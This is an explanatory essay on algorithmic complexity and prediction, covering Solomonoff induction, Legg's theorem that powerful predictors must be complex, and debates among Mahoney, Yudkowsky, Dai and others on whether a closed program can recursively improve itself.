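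The usual reply is to require a natural machine, one with a small, ordinary set of instructions and no hidden threats. Most people would accept that the machine in Leike and Hutter's construction is contrived, but nobody has a definition of "natural" that picks out a single machine, and the machines people would accept can still differ by enough bits to matter. Another remedy is to make the agent try unpromising actions now and then. This would correct AIXI's false belief in the case above, but it would ruin an agent in a world where the threat was real. A third reply is that any agent has to start with some assumptions, so Solomonoff's are no worse than others. That is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that made AIXI attractive as a definition of intelligence, that it was the best possible agent whatever the environment.

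## The view that a powerful predictor must be complex

Solomonoff induction takes a few lines to define and eventually learns to predict any computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a high complexity must itself have about that complexity, so a page-long program cannot do this. The theorem supports the view that more intelligence requires a longer description, but how much it does so depends on which sequences need the extra length.

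### What it means to learn a sequence

The theorem concerns endless sequences of zeros and ones that some program can print, symbol by symbol. K(ω) is again the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence ω. A predictor p is a program that reads any finite beginning of a sequence, stops after a finite time, and outputs 0 or 1 as its guess at the next symbol. Legg lets it use as much time and memory as it likes. It can learn to predict ω = x₁x₂x₃… if there is a number m such that

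p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m

In other words, it makes only finitely many mistakes. The predictor that always answers 0 learns 0110000… after two of them.

Under this definition, a predictor can get the first trillion symbols wrong and still learn the sequence, and nobody has to know when its mistakes will end. But a predictor that makes one mistake in every million symbols for ever hasn't learned the sequence, although it would be excellent for most purposes.

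### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

For any predictor, one can write a program that prints a sequence the predictor always gets wrong. The program runs the predictor on the empty string and prints the opposite of its guess, then keeps running it on the output so far and printing the opposite of each new guess. If the predictor first guesses 0 and afterwards repeats the last symbol, the program prints the simple sequence 101010….

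A cleverer predictor finds the longest ending of the sequence so far that also appeared earlier, and guesses the symbol that followed it the last time. If no ending appeared earlier, it repeats the last symbol. Its first guess is 1.

| Sequence so far | Longest ending that occurred before | Guess | Symbol printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | none | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | none | 1 | 0 |
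| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01001 | 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 010011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0100110 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The defeating sequence continues 0100110101110001… and looks patternless. But a second predictor could get every symbol right by running the original predictor and reversing its answers. The reversed predictor is defeated by 111111…, on which the original makes no mistakes.

The program that prints the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a short loop around it. So the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor:

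K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

Here K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p, and c is the length of the loop. If the loop takes 100 bits, a predictor of 1,000 bits is wrong about every symbol of some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,100 bits. Assigning probabilities instead of making definite guesses doesn't help much, because the loop can always print the symbol with the lower probability, which is never more than one half.

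### Universal or computable

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents it as a conflict between requiring a prediction method to eventually get every computable pattern right and requiring the method to be computable. No method can meet both requirements, because every computable method fails on some computable sequence. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, likewise see "no hope" for a computable algorithm that can learn any computable data.

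Solomonoff's mixture M meets the first demand but not the second. Its supporters often say that it comes close to being computable, since a program can find better and better lower bounds on the weight M(x) of any string x. Sterkenburg points out that the same isn't true of the predictions, which are ratios of two such weights. Suppose a program could also approximate the predicted probability of a 1 from below. One could then print 1s until the program had confirmed that the probability of another 1 was above one half, print a 0 instead, and start again. This would give a computable sequence on which the mixture was badly wrong infinitely often, contradicting the guarantee that it learns every computable sequence. A program can still produce estimates that converge on the right probability, but they may move up and down on the way, with no indication of how far off they are.

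Anyone who uses such estimates has to stop and guess eventually. If a program decides when to stop, the program and the estimates together form a computable predictor, so some sequence defeats it. Neth uses this point in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) against two common defences of Solomonoff induction. Supporters answer the charge that it is uncomputable by saying that computable approximations will do, and the charge that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by saying that the predictions will converge with enough data. But that convergence is a property of the exact mixtures, and two computable approximations can disagree for ever.

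Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on running time, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable predictor. He makes the same complaint about work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that certain neural networks favour functions with short descriptions under a standard compression method, and suggested a link with Solomonoff's theory. He thinks the finding may well matter, but as evidence of one particular bias, and that the useful question is which data that bias suits.

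### Learning every sequence up to a given complexity

With a universal predictor ruled out, Legg asked for less: a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Such a predictor still has a defeating sequence, which must have complexity above n, since the predictor learns everything up to there. But the defeating sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c. Therefore

K(p) > n − c

If the loop takes 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n = 10,000 must have a complexity of more than 9,900. For n below 100, the theorem puts no limit on how simple the predictor can be.

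A predictor only slightly longer than this minimum is enough. Some programs of at most n bits print endless sequences, and the others eventually stop printing. The predictor stores h, the number of programs that print endlessly. To guess symbol k + 1, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 symbols. It then chooses one whose first k symbols match the data and guesses that program's next symbol. For small k, the h programs may include some that later stop printing. Once k is large enough, only programs that print endlessly remain, and the data eventually rule out every one whose output differs from the sequence being predicted.

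There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits, so storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log(n + 1) bits. For n = 10,000, that is 10,028 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the predictor. The necessary and sufficient lengths differ only by a logarithmic term and constants.

Almost all of those bits go into h. Without h, the predictor couldn't determine whether a program that had printed nothing for a billion steps was stuck or just slow, so it couldn't determine when to stop waiting. The extra length therefore holds information about which programs run forever, not about patterns in the data, and Legg remarks that a predictor can't acquire this information just by observing the sequence.

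The argument so far leaves open that each short predictor might fail only on sequences that some other short predictor can learn. Legg ruled this out by constructing a single sequence, with a complexity of about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He starts with a larger predictor that counts the mistakes of all the valid predictors shorter than n and always follows the one with the fewest. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what this larger predictor predicts, so the current leader makes a mistake at every step. As there are only finitely many candidates, every count grows without limit. If the only candidates were "always 0" and "always 1", with ties going to "always 0", the sequence would be 101010…, and each would be wrong half the time. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) describes the elementary results on prediction as already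 well known, and claims as his own the more significant ones towards the end of the chapter, where this construction appears.

### Predictors that no proof can certify

The thesis chapter ends with a result related to Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. Legg proved that every consistent formal system that can express the statement "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" has a limit on n. Above that limit, the system can't prove the statement for any particular predictor p, although it is true of infinitely many.

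Suppose the system could. A program could then go through all the system's proofs in order until it found one for the chosen n, and print the predictor p that the proof was about. This program needs the axioms, a proof checker and n, and n takes only about log n + 2 log log n bits. So p would have a short description. But by the previous theorem K(p) must be more than n − c, which is a contradiction for large n.

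Legg estimates that the threshold is of the order of 1,000 for reasonable formal systems and machines, but he doesn't show a calculation. Such a figure would result if the axioms, the proof checker and the loop in the diagonal argument took 980 bits together. Specifying n = 1,000 would add about 17 more, so the total would be less than n, which gives the contradiction. The estimate is in effect a guess at how briefly one can write down the axioms and a checker. Even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold is small compared with the size of ordinary software.

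The theorem doesn't rule out having such a predictor. Above the threshold, one could still write out a version of the predictor described earlier for each possible value of h. One of these programs would be right, but no proof in the system could certify which one.

Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and that mathematics can't be used to discover extremely powerful learning algorithms. This conclusion is too broad if "powerful" has its everyday meaning. The theorem applies to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. It doesn't rule out proofs about predictors that learn nearly all the sequences anyone could care about, and Legg's paper contains such a proof.

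### What a short predictor can learn

A predictor can be far simpler than the sequences it learns. Legg gives the example of a million coin flips followed by zeros forever. This sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a predictor that always answers 0 learns it after about 500,000 mistakes. The example may seem like a trick because the complicated part ends.

His other example, in which the million coin flips repeat endlessly, is better. A short predictor can find the shortest block whose repetition fits everything so far and guess that the repetition will continue. It does no better than chance during the first million symbols, but soon after the repetition starts it is always right. The rest of the sequence, from any point on, is still about as complex as the whole. The predictor didn't need those million bits in its program because it got them from the data.

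The same is true of a very large class of sequences. Legg describes one fixed, short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program computes the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps whenever n is large enough. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps those that have printed at least n + 1 symbols and match the data so far, picks the first in an order that puts shorter programs first, and guesses that program's symbol n + 1. Once n is large enough, a correct program is always among those it keeps. Each program ahead of the correct one can cause only one wrong guess, because it then no longer matches the data.

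The digits of pi qualify, as does the output of any program that takes a roughly constant time per symbol. A sequence falls outside the class only if every program that computes it keeps exceeding the limit. At n = 100 the limit is about 10^30 steps, which would take a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years, and the limit doubles with each further symbol. A short predictor still exists if the limit grows much faster than 2^n, for example as 2^(2^n). As Legg says, the sequences that need long predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute.

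No observation could show that a source was producing one of these sequences, because every record is finite and every finite record is also the beginning of an easily computed sequence, such as the one that continues with zeros forever. This somewhat weakens Sterkenburg's objection that a computable approximation to Solomonoff induction must lose its universality. Legg's short predictor does lose universality, but only on sequences that nobody could compute in practice.

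Nobody could run this predictor either. After 100 symbols, it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each. A single guess therefore takes about 2^202 steps, which is roughly the age of the universe in Planck times.

Learning in the limit also doesn't account for how many mistakes come first, which can depend heavily on the method. Legg and colleagues compare learners that start with a list of hypotheses, including the true one, and give each a weight. A learner's total error is the sum, over an endless run, of the squared distances between the predicted and true probabilities. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−20), a learner that averages over all the hypotheses has a total error of at most 13.9. For a learner that always follows the single most probable hypothesis, the bound is about 22 million. Its error is often much lower, but in some cases a bound of this size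 is needed.

### Paying in time instead of length

Legg remarks that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, provided that reversing one symbol adds little complexity. This is consistent with the existence of a short predictor that learns every quickly computed sequence, because that predictor takes a long time to run and is therefore complex by these measures.

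Suppose the complexity of a sequence combines the length of its program with the time it takes per symbol, and the complexity of a predictor combines its length with the time it takes per guess. The sequence that defeats a predictor is then only slightly more complex than the predictor, because its program runs the predictor once for each symbol and outputs the opposite of its guess. By the same reasoning as before, a predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must have about that complexity too. But this complexity may come from time instead of length. Legg's short predictor takes about 2^(2n+2) steps to make a guess after n symbols. The sequence that defeats it takes at least as long to compute, so it falls outside the class with the limit of 2^n.

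For predictors that people can run, this version matters more than the original. If a 1,000-bit predictor takes a billion steps per guess, a program of about 1,100 bits can generate a sequence that defeats it, using slightly more than a billion steps per symbol. An ordinary laptop could print that sequence at about one symbol a second. So every fast, simple predictor fails on some sequence that is nearly as fast and simple to generate. But a predictor doesn't have to be much longer to learn that sequence too. Legg's short predictor would eventually learn it, because generating the first n symbols takes about n billion steps, which is fewer than 2^n once n reaches 36.

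A version of the problem between these extremes is hard to find. If only the programs that generate the sequences have a time limit, the short predictor makes the problem trivial. Legg notes that limiting their memory has the same effect, because a program with limited memory that keeps producing symbols can spend only a limited time on each. He suggests restricting both the generators and the predictors, and taking into account how quickly a predictor learns, but expects the analysis to be much harder.

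### Whether more length means more ability

Making a predictor more complex doesn't necessarily let it learn more sequences. Suppose a predictor guesses a fixed list of a million coin flips for the first million symbols, then always guesses 0. Any program that behaves this way needs about a million bits, so K(p) is high, but the predictor learns the same sequences as one that always guesses 0. Legg's theorem shows that high complexity is necessary for learning every sequence of complexity up to a high n, but this example shows that it isn't sufficient.

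Ability can also grow with almost no increase in length. Changing the time limit in Legg's short predictor from 2^n to 2^(2^n) takes a few bits, and the new predictor learns every sequence the lemma guarantees for the old one, along with many slower ones. Yet the theorem's n may not rise at all. If the short predictor takes 1,000 bits, its n can't be much above 1,100, whereas the predictor that stores h reaches n = 10,000 with a little over 10,028 bits. The long predictor does better only on sequences that would take impossibly long to compute. It doesn't learn the endless repetition of a million coin flips, which the short one does, because no program of at most 10,000 bits prints that sequence.

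Legg extends his results to agents that learn from rewards. An environment can reward an agent for each correct guess at the next symbol of a sequence, so an agent that learns to get the full reward in every such environment up to a given complexity is also a predictor and must be just as long. Failing in one such environment barely lowers an agent's score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, since an environment with a complexity of 1,100 bits has a weight of only 2^(−1,100).

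## The argument that no program can build a smarter one, and the reply

If a predictor that learns every sequence up to a high complexity must itself be long, and a closed system can't become much more complex than the program it started from, it seems that no machine cut off from the world could build one smarter than itself. Matt Mahoney put the pieces of this argument together in June 2008, in a message to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman artificial intelligence. He was looking for a working model of recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system improves itself or its successor and the improvement helps it to make the next one. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, knew of none, and listed reasons for and against thinking it possible. One reason against was that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can't output a machine of greater algorithmic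 complexity. To get from there to the conclusion takes three premises:

1. The process uses only information that the first program already contains.
2. A program that outputs another program is itself a description of it, so the second can't be more complex than the first.
3. A more intelligent program must be more complex than a less intelligent one.

The first two premises are Mahoney's. He excluded outside advice and selection by an outside judge so that the agents would have to work out their improvements themselves. The AI entrepreneur Anton Troynikov relied on the third when he made the argument in a Twitter thread, taking intelligence to mean accuracy of prediction. Suppose a program p1 writes a program p2 that predicts better. By the third premise, p2 is more complex than p1. But p1 amounts to a description of p2, so p2 can't be more complex than p1, which is a contradiction.

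The argument can also start from the goal, a program S that is more intelligent than every program of lower complexity. A machine less complex than S can output S by printing every string in turn, but it can't single S out. Either no such S exists, because beyond some length further complexity stops helping, or the machine gets the missing bits from outside, or its self-improvement stops short of S. Legg's theorem excludes the first possibility for predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, but that possibility could still hold for all practical purposes. If the best practicable way of thinking takes less space to write down than everything people have ever written, and a machine can read all of that, the limit on its self-improvement is too high to matter.

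A highly complex S must also be hard to recognise. If a short program could test whether a given program was at least as good as S, another short program could try all programs in order and print the first that passed. That program would be at least as intelligent as S but have a much shorter description, which contradicts the definition of S. So the ceiling applies only to kinds of intelligence for which no short test exists.

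Mahoney didn't regard the matter as settled. He thought self-improvement was possible, partly because he estimated that evolution had used only about 10^7 bits of genetic information to produce brains that can learn about 10^9 bits. He inferred that nothing about our cognitive capacity prevents us from understanding our own code, which on these figures would fill 1.25 megabytes, a hundredth of what a brain can hold. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is less optimistic. He points out in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that people already have access to their DNA and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Being able to store a text isn't enough to understand it. Mahoney's figures seem more useful as a check on the first premise, because a brain that has learned 10^9 bits is far more complex than its genome, having taken in the additional information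 through the senses.

### Mahoney's proof and the logarithmic correction

In September 2008 Mahoney sent the list a draft paper with a formal definition of recursive self-improvement, which Yampolskiy summarises. A goal is a function G that gives a score to any number a program might print. P(t) is the number that program P prints when it receives t as input and has t steps to finish, or 0 if it doesn't finish. P has goal G if, from some point on, extra time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. One program improves on another if both have goal G and, roughly, the first scores higher at some times and doesn't fall behind. The input −1 makes a program print its successor. P1 is recursively self-improving if repeating this step with each new program produces an endless sequence P1, P2, P3, … in which each program improves on the one before.

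Such a program is easy to write. Let the score be the number printed, with larger numbers scoring higher. P1 prints t, P2 prints 2t, P3 prints 3t, and on input −1 each prints a copy of itself with the multiplier raised by one. This example is trivial, but Mahoney also described his own as "rather trivial".

His theorem limits how complex the later programs can be, by the same reasoning that limits the state of a closed system after t steps. P1 and the number n are enough to produce Pn, so

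K(Pn) ≤ K(P1) + log n + 2 log log n + c

After a billion generations, the two logarithmic terms add up to about 40 bits. Yampolskiy infers from the result that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The logarithm also corrects the second premise, which is false as Mahoney first stated it. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample on the list. Each machine prints a copy of itself that differs only in its model number, which is one higher. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many can be no more complex than the first. At some point, then, a machine no more complex than the first must print one that is more complex than the first. Yudkowsky's statement about closed systems needed the same correction.

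The correction makes little difference to the argument, because de Blanc's machines become more complex without getting smarter. Even if all 40 bits were of the most useful kind, a predictor that had learned every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 could raise that limit to about 10,040 under Legg's minimum.

A more damaging objection concerns what the theorem is about. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, argued that a program "rewriting itself" is an illusion because program and data are not really different. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from peg to peg. A recursive solution keeps a list of pending moves in memory, and that list can be seen as a program that keeps changing, although the program that solves the puzzle stays the same. Mahoney agreed that his definitions did not distinguish recursive self-improvement from a simple program with a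 goal, meaning one whose output improves with more time.

This makes Yampolskiy's inference doubtful. If the theorem covers every closed program that does better with more time, and a gain of a few dozen bits means hardly any gain in knowledge, then no long computation can teach anyone much. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave a counterexample. A short program can go through all formal proofs in order and print the first one that proves Fermat's Last Theorem. This proof has very low algorithmic complexity, because the program needs only the axioms, a proof checker and the statement of the theorem to find it. Yet mathematicians took more than 350 years to find a proof. The commenter wanted to show that K doesn't match what mathematicians mean by a complicated proof, but the example also shows that the number of bits gained has little to do with the value of what a computation finds.

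McCabe (2008), replying in Mahoney's thread, made a similar point about hardware. He accepted the non-growth rule but thought that K wasn't what anyone cared about. A billion PCs can do far more than one, though their complexity is probably within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's. If the PCs are identical, the complexities differ only by the 40 bits or so needed to write "a billion".

After Denis's criticism, Mahoney tried to save the distinction by returning to the first premise. He proposed that a self-improving agent may use only information available at the start, and must know its goal and be able to measure its own progress. Under this definition, books on how to write books and computer-aided design of faster computers might count as self-improvement, but machine learning, human education and evolution would not. The restriction keeps the theorem true but means it doesn't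 apply to a system that improves by training on new data.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* accepts that closed systems can't gain complexity but disputes the third premise. He first argues that adding his bucket of random bits to a system would raise its complexity without making it more capable.

Next he argues that a system with very little complexity could have enormous ability. His example is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe, given unlimited memory and time. Life appears on one of the planets, evolves intelligence, develops science and spreads, until its descendants form an economy of superintelligent minds across many galaxies. The program then flashes a mathematical problem across their sky, with instructions for answering and a threat to destroy their universe if the answer is wrong. By the definition of K, this civilisation and everything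 it has learned contain about 400 bits. The programmer who wrote the program over a couple of months is far more complex. So is any single mind in the civilisation, just as the Earth is more complex than the universe. Yet the civilisation is more powerful than the programmer or any one of its minds.

He then explains where such a civilisation could have got its mathematical ability. Its later minds learned by methods that earlier minds had judged reliable, and so on back to the first intelligent creatures. Those creatures got their ability to learn from natural selection, which keeps what works, and natural selection followed from the simulated physics. In his view, everything the civilisation believes about mathematics comes from induction in one form or another, and develops without input from outside the simulation.

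Several commenters objected to the small numbers because nobody has a complete theory of physics, and such a theory might need a long description of the universe's initial state as well as the laws. The criticism is fair, but the argument doesn't need the figure to be that low. Even a million bits to describe a universe with life would be only a tenth of Mahoney's estimate for the human genome.

The last step of the reply concerns the minimum size of a program that solves the halting problem, which is to decide which programs ever stop. Yudkowsky stresses that this minimum sets only an upper limit on what a solver of a given size can do. Most Turing machines with 500 states (the internal configurations their rules distinguish) that look like halting solvers would fall far short of handling all machines of up to 500 states, and he wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if any of them could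 handle all machines of up to 50.

He lost this bet in the comments. Among the programs of at most N bits that halt, one runs for longest. A solver can contain that program and run it alongside any other program of at most N bits. If the other program is still running when the longest-running one stops, it will never halt. The solver needs N bits plus a constant, so it can almost exactly reach the limit on program length. The same trick gives Legg's predictor its near-minimal length. For machines measured by states, a published bound implies that fewer than 156 states are enough to produce a time limit that covers all 50-state machines. That leaves more than 300 of the 500 states for the rest of the solver.

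Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence still couldn't obtain that machine through any amount of thought or observation, unless it used a method of reasoning that was bound to go wrong somewhere. His main point therefore still holds, because although the machine exists, nobody can tell which candidate it is, and making a solver more complex doesn't help identify it.

A short closed program can produce the bits it needs without being able to use them. Suppose it runs all programs of up to 10,000 bits in parallel and counts the ones that have stopped. The count must eventually be right, and from then on the program's state contains enough information to settle whether each remaining program will stop. This doesn't violate the logarithmic limit, because the count takes so long to become final that the logarithm of the time is more than about 10,000 bits. But nothing in the program indicates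 when the count is final. Its complexity has therefore increased by 10,000 bits, and they are the right bits, but it can't reliably answer any more questions than before.

### What outside input can add

One might still object that a system has to look at the world to become better at mathematics. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes on or off to show whether a given program halts. A system that trusted the light could solve problems that no closed system can solve. But it could not check the answers unless it already had the ability they were supposed to provide, so its builder must have designed it to trust the light, and the light must happen to be right. No such light exists in a computable universe.

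He argues more generally that a closed system with unlimited memory can write out every sensory experience it could have within some number of steps, together with its own reaction to each, while adding almost nothing to its complexity. If one of those experiences is reading a brilliant proof, the system will find the proof this way too. Looking at real stars can therefore show the system where in the universe it is, but can't teach it any mathematics it couldn't have learned without looking.

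The cryptographer Wei Dai thought this was an important mistake, but that it didn't affect Yudkowsky's conclusion about self-improvement. Dai (2005), *is induction unformalizable?*, had already described a similar case, in which aliens offer to sell humanity sealed black boxes that they say solve the halting problem, one query an hour, and scientists who test a free sample find no evidence against the claim. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Dai explained how people could come to trust such a box. Someone who wants a proof of a statement writes a program that searches for one and halts only if the first bit of the proof it finds is a 1. The box's answer gives that bit, and the same method gives the rest, one at a time, until there is a complete proof that anyone can check. At one query an hour, a proof of 10,000 bits would take about 14 months.

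By Yudkowsky's standard the checked proofs aren't new knowledge, since a closed system with unlimited time would find them all. Only the answers that have no proof would be new, and to accept those one would have to rely on the box's record. Yudkowsky answered that this is reasonable only if a true halting solver seems more likely than a box slightly smarter than oneself. But he also describes his simulated creatures accepting the ordinary axioms of arithmetic because the axioms have never led to a contradiction. If a good record can justify belief in the axioms, it's hard to see why it couldn't justify belief in the box. Dai seems right about this, although it matters only in a universe that contains such boxes.

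Their disagreement extends to Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses are all programs, so the hypothesis that a box solves the halting problem isn't among them. When the subject came up again in Dai (2009), *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Yudkowsky replied that the mixture is only meant to do as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe. The universe itself need not be computable, and if a person's reasoning is computable, it is already in the mixture. Dai's best counterexample, from the comments on the 2008 essay, was a sequence in which each run of 1s is as long as the longest running time of any halting program of a certain size. A mathematician who noticed the pattern would expect each run to last longer than any computable estimate, and would bet accordingly. But because the mathematician could write down the right odds only in a notation that no program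 can evaluate, as Dai came to accept, the example doesn't contradict the guarantee for computable reasoners.

When computing power is limited, outside input can provide justified mathematical knowledge. Mahoney gives the example of the product of two random 1,000-digit primes. Nobody knows a way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product in a realistic time, but if they come from outside, a laptop can check them with one multiplication. Commenters raised this objection with Yudkowsky, citing the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find (P ≠ NP). He replied that the discussion assumed unlimited, though finite, computing power inside the system. His position is consistent, but real systems lack that power, so his claim that a system could learn the same mathematics without outside input doesn't apply to them.

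A system needs outside input to learn ordinary facts, however much computing power it has. If someone flips ten coins out of sight, a closed system has one chance in 1,024 of naming the result, and so does any successor it builds. This intuition probably makes the original argument attractive. It is correct about the coins, but it does not settle how much a system could still work out from the information it already has.

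### The cost of the simulated civilisation

The 400-bit civilisation also depends on unlimited computing, on a much larger scale. The 10^44 organisms in Yudkowsky's simulated tournament match one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth. If simulating each one took a single operation, a machine performing 10^18 operations a second would need about 3 × 10^18 years, more than 200 million times the age of the universe. A real simulation would need far more than one operation per creature, and this calculation covers only one planet.

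This objection doesn't save the argument from complexity. K ignores running time, so anyone who claims that K by itself makes self-improvement impossible has to accept counterexamples that take absurdly long to run. But the objection does limit what one can infer from the civilisation example. The example shows that being short doesn't prevent a program from having great ability, but it gives no reason to expect that any program on an actual computer will achieve it. Yudkowsky concedes that a closed mind running on a laptop might be much more limited in practice.

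He also concedes a theoretical limit. A self-improving mind without senses shouldn't be able to determine the hundredth Busy Beaver number, which is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with 100 states can take before it halts. A civilisation of comparable power would fit into a machine with fewer states, so some 100-state machines would baffle it. He guesses that humanity's descendants, given infinite time and space, might agree on the fifteenth number or perhaps the twentieth. Mahoney's argument predicts this kind of limit, but it is far above what a machine would need to surpass people.

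### Whether a program can judge its successor

Mahoney listed another reason for doubt that doesn't involve K. If an agent could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent, he wrote, it would already be that smart. Yampolskiy offers a formal version. Suppose a program can't solve problems of a certain difficulty, and then modifies itself so that it can. The modification could be part of solving such a problem, in which case the original program could solve it after all. This contradicts the assumption, so no such modification is possible.

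The proof counts everything a program will ever do, including whatever it builds, as something it can do now. By that standard, a person who spends a month alone in a room working out how to solve a Rubik's cube could already solve it on the first day. Yudkowsky dismisses this kind of reasoning as "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". The contradiction disappears once a time limit is added, because a person can be unable to solve a cube within an hour on the first day and able to do so on the thirtieth.

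The part of Mahoney's remark about testing is more serious. He required the parent alone to decide which of its offspring survive, and a parent that can't recognise improvement can't select for it. Five days after his first message, Mahoney considered tests that are hard to pass but easy to mark, such as factoring large numbers, proving theorems, or finding a shorter program that prints a given copy of Wikipedia. In one version, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself and plays chess against it, and the loser is deleted. He saw two flaws in this. The altered copy might break the rules, for example by killing its opponent after losing its queen. And if the agents ever solved chess, there would be nothing left to improve.

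Factoring ever larger numbers avoids the second flaw, because the test never runs out. Mahoney objected that no problems are provably hard, and that people believe factoring is hard only because many have failed at it. Success would therefore prove only that an agent is slightly more intelligent than those who failed. The first claim is too strong, because theorists have proved that some problems, including chess on boards of unlimited size, take exponential time. But they have no such proof for any problem whose solutions are easy to check, which is the kind Mahoney needs.

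A parent also may not need a proof. If it can factor 100-digit numbers in an hour and its successor can factor 120-digit numbers in the same time, the successor is better at factoring, whether or not factoring is hard in an absolute sense. The parent can't conclude from this that the successor is more intelligent in general. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and a parent with a collection of narrow tests has the same problem. In Mahoney's last proposal, parent and child set each other problems whose solutions are easy to check, and again the loser dies. He expected this to fail because random changes make the average child less intelligent than its parent, and the contest might not be accurate enough to make up for that. Whether it is accurate enough would depend on the test and the rate of change, and one could measure this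 in a simulation, as he suggested.

### The shortest program at its level

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply to Troynikov's thread, accepts that a successor can't be more complex than its maker but questions whether that makes it worse. A short program can specify an ideal Bayesian reasoner, setting aside the problem of computing its answers. A flawed reasoner can be much more complex, because a full description has to include the mistakes it makes in each situation.

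For example, suppose p1 contains 100 measured positions of a ball thrown on the Moon, and predicts the positions in between by joining the points with straight lines. Each position takes two numbers. If the measurement errors make the last six bits of each number effectively random, p1 contains about 1,200 bits that no program can compress. A better predictor, p2, contains the formula for a parabola and five numbers, for the ball's initial position, its initial velocity and the strength of gravity. It is shorter than p1 and more accurate, because it leaves out most of the measurement errors. If p1 also includes a routine for fitting curves, it can produce p2 with no further input. So a closed program can build a better predictor than itself, and the new program can be less complex.

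Troynikov's argument may contain an unstated assumption that would block this example. He described the complexity of p1 as the minimum for its level of intelligence, and several readers took him to mean that p1 is the shortest program that predicts as well as it does. This assumption makes the argument much better. Suppose the shortest program with an error rate of 20% on some body of data takes 5,000 bits, and the shortest with an error rate of 10% takes 8,000. If a 5,000-bit program printed a predictor with a 10% error rate, it would be a description of that predictor, whose complexity would then be little more than 5,000 bits. By assumption, no predictor that accurate has so low a complexity, so the 5,000-bit program can't print one.

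The argument depends on the restriction to the shortest program. A 9,000-bit program with an error rate of 20% could print the better predictor without contradiction, though whether it does depends on what those bits contain. People or a training process would produce the first program in a self-improving sequence, and neither is likely to produce the shortest possible one. Even entrants for the Hutter Prize, who try to write the shortest possible description of one file, keep finding shorter ones. Ordinary software, whose authors don't try to minimise its length, must be much further from the minimum.

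Nor could anyone show that a large program was the shortest at its level. A program that prints the data can also predict it without error. So a proof that no program under a million bits predicts the data to some standard would also prove that the data's complexity is close to a million bits, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof.

Even where the repaired argument applies, it rules out less than it seems to. If the 5,000-bit program could write the better predictor, it could also run it and give its predictions as its own, so its error rate would already be 10%. The error rate of a program that is the shortest at its level therefore already includes, by definition, any improvement its own computations can produce. Those computations might include writing and running a series of improved versions of itself before it answers, which most people would call self-improvement. Allowing only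 an hour for each prediction separates a program from what it builds, but it also removes the contradiction, because a 5,000-bit program might need a year to write a successor that achieves the lower error rate within the hour. The successor's low complexity is no obstacle, since the 8,000-bit minimum now applies only to programs that produce their predictions within an hour from the start.

Yampolskiy argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems that reach it will shrink their source code to gain speed, until they all arrive at the smallest program with that level of ability. But shorter programs are often slower. A program that stores a table of results is longer than one that recomputes them, but it runs faster. Similarly, the shortest description of a trained network may be the program that trains it from scratch, which would have to run before the network could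 be used. A system optimising for speed would therefore usually have a reason to keep its code longer than the minimum.

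## How much description it takes to hit a narrow target

Suppose one of the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits is the target, the objective ranks every string by the number of positions in which it agrees with the target, and the baseline measure counts all strings equally. Optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one produced. No other string ranks as high as the target, so a system that produces it has an optimisation power of a million bits. The system's own description may be a million bits long or a few hundred, depending mostly on how the system gets its information about the target.

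### One string in 2^1,000,000

Suppose a million coin flips choose the target, and a program prints its best guess without receiving any input. If the guess is right, the program is a description of the target, so the program can't be shorter than the target's algorithmic complexity, which is almost certainly within a few dozen bits of a million.

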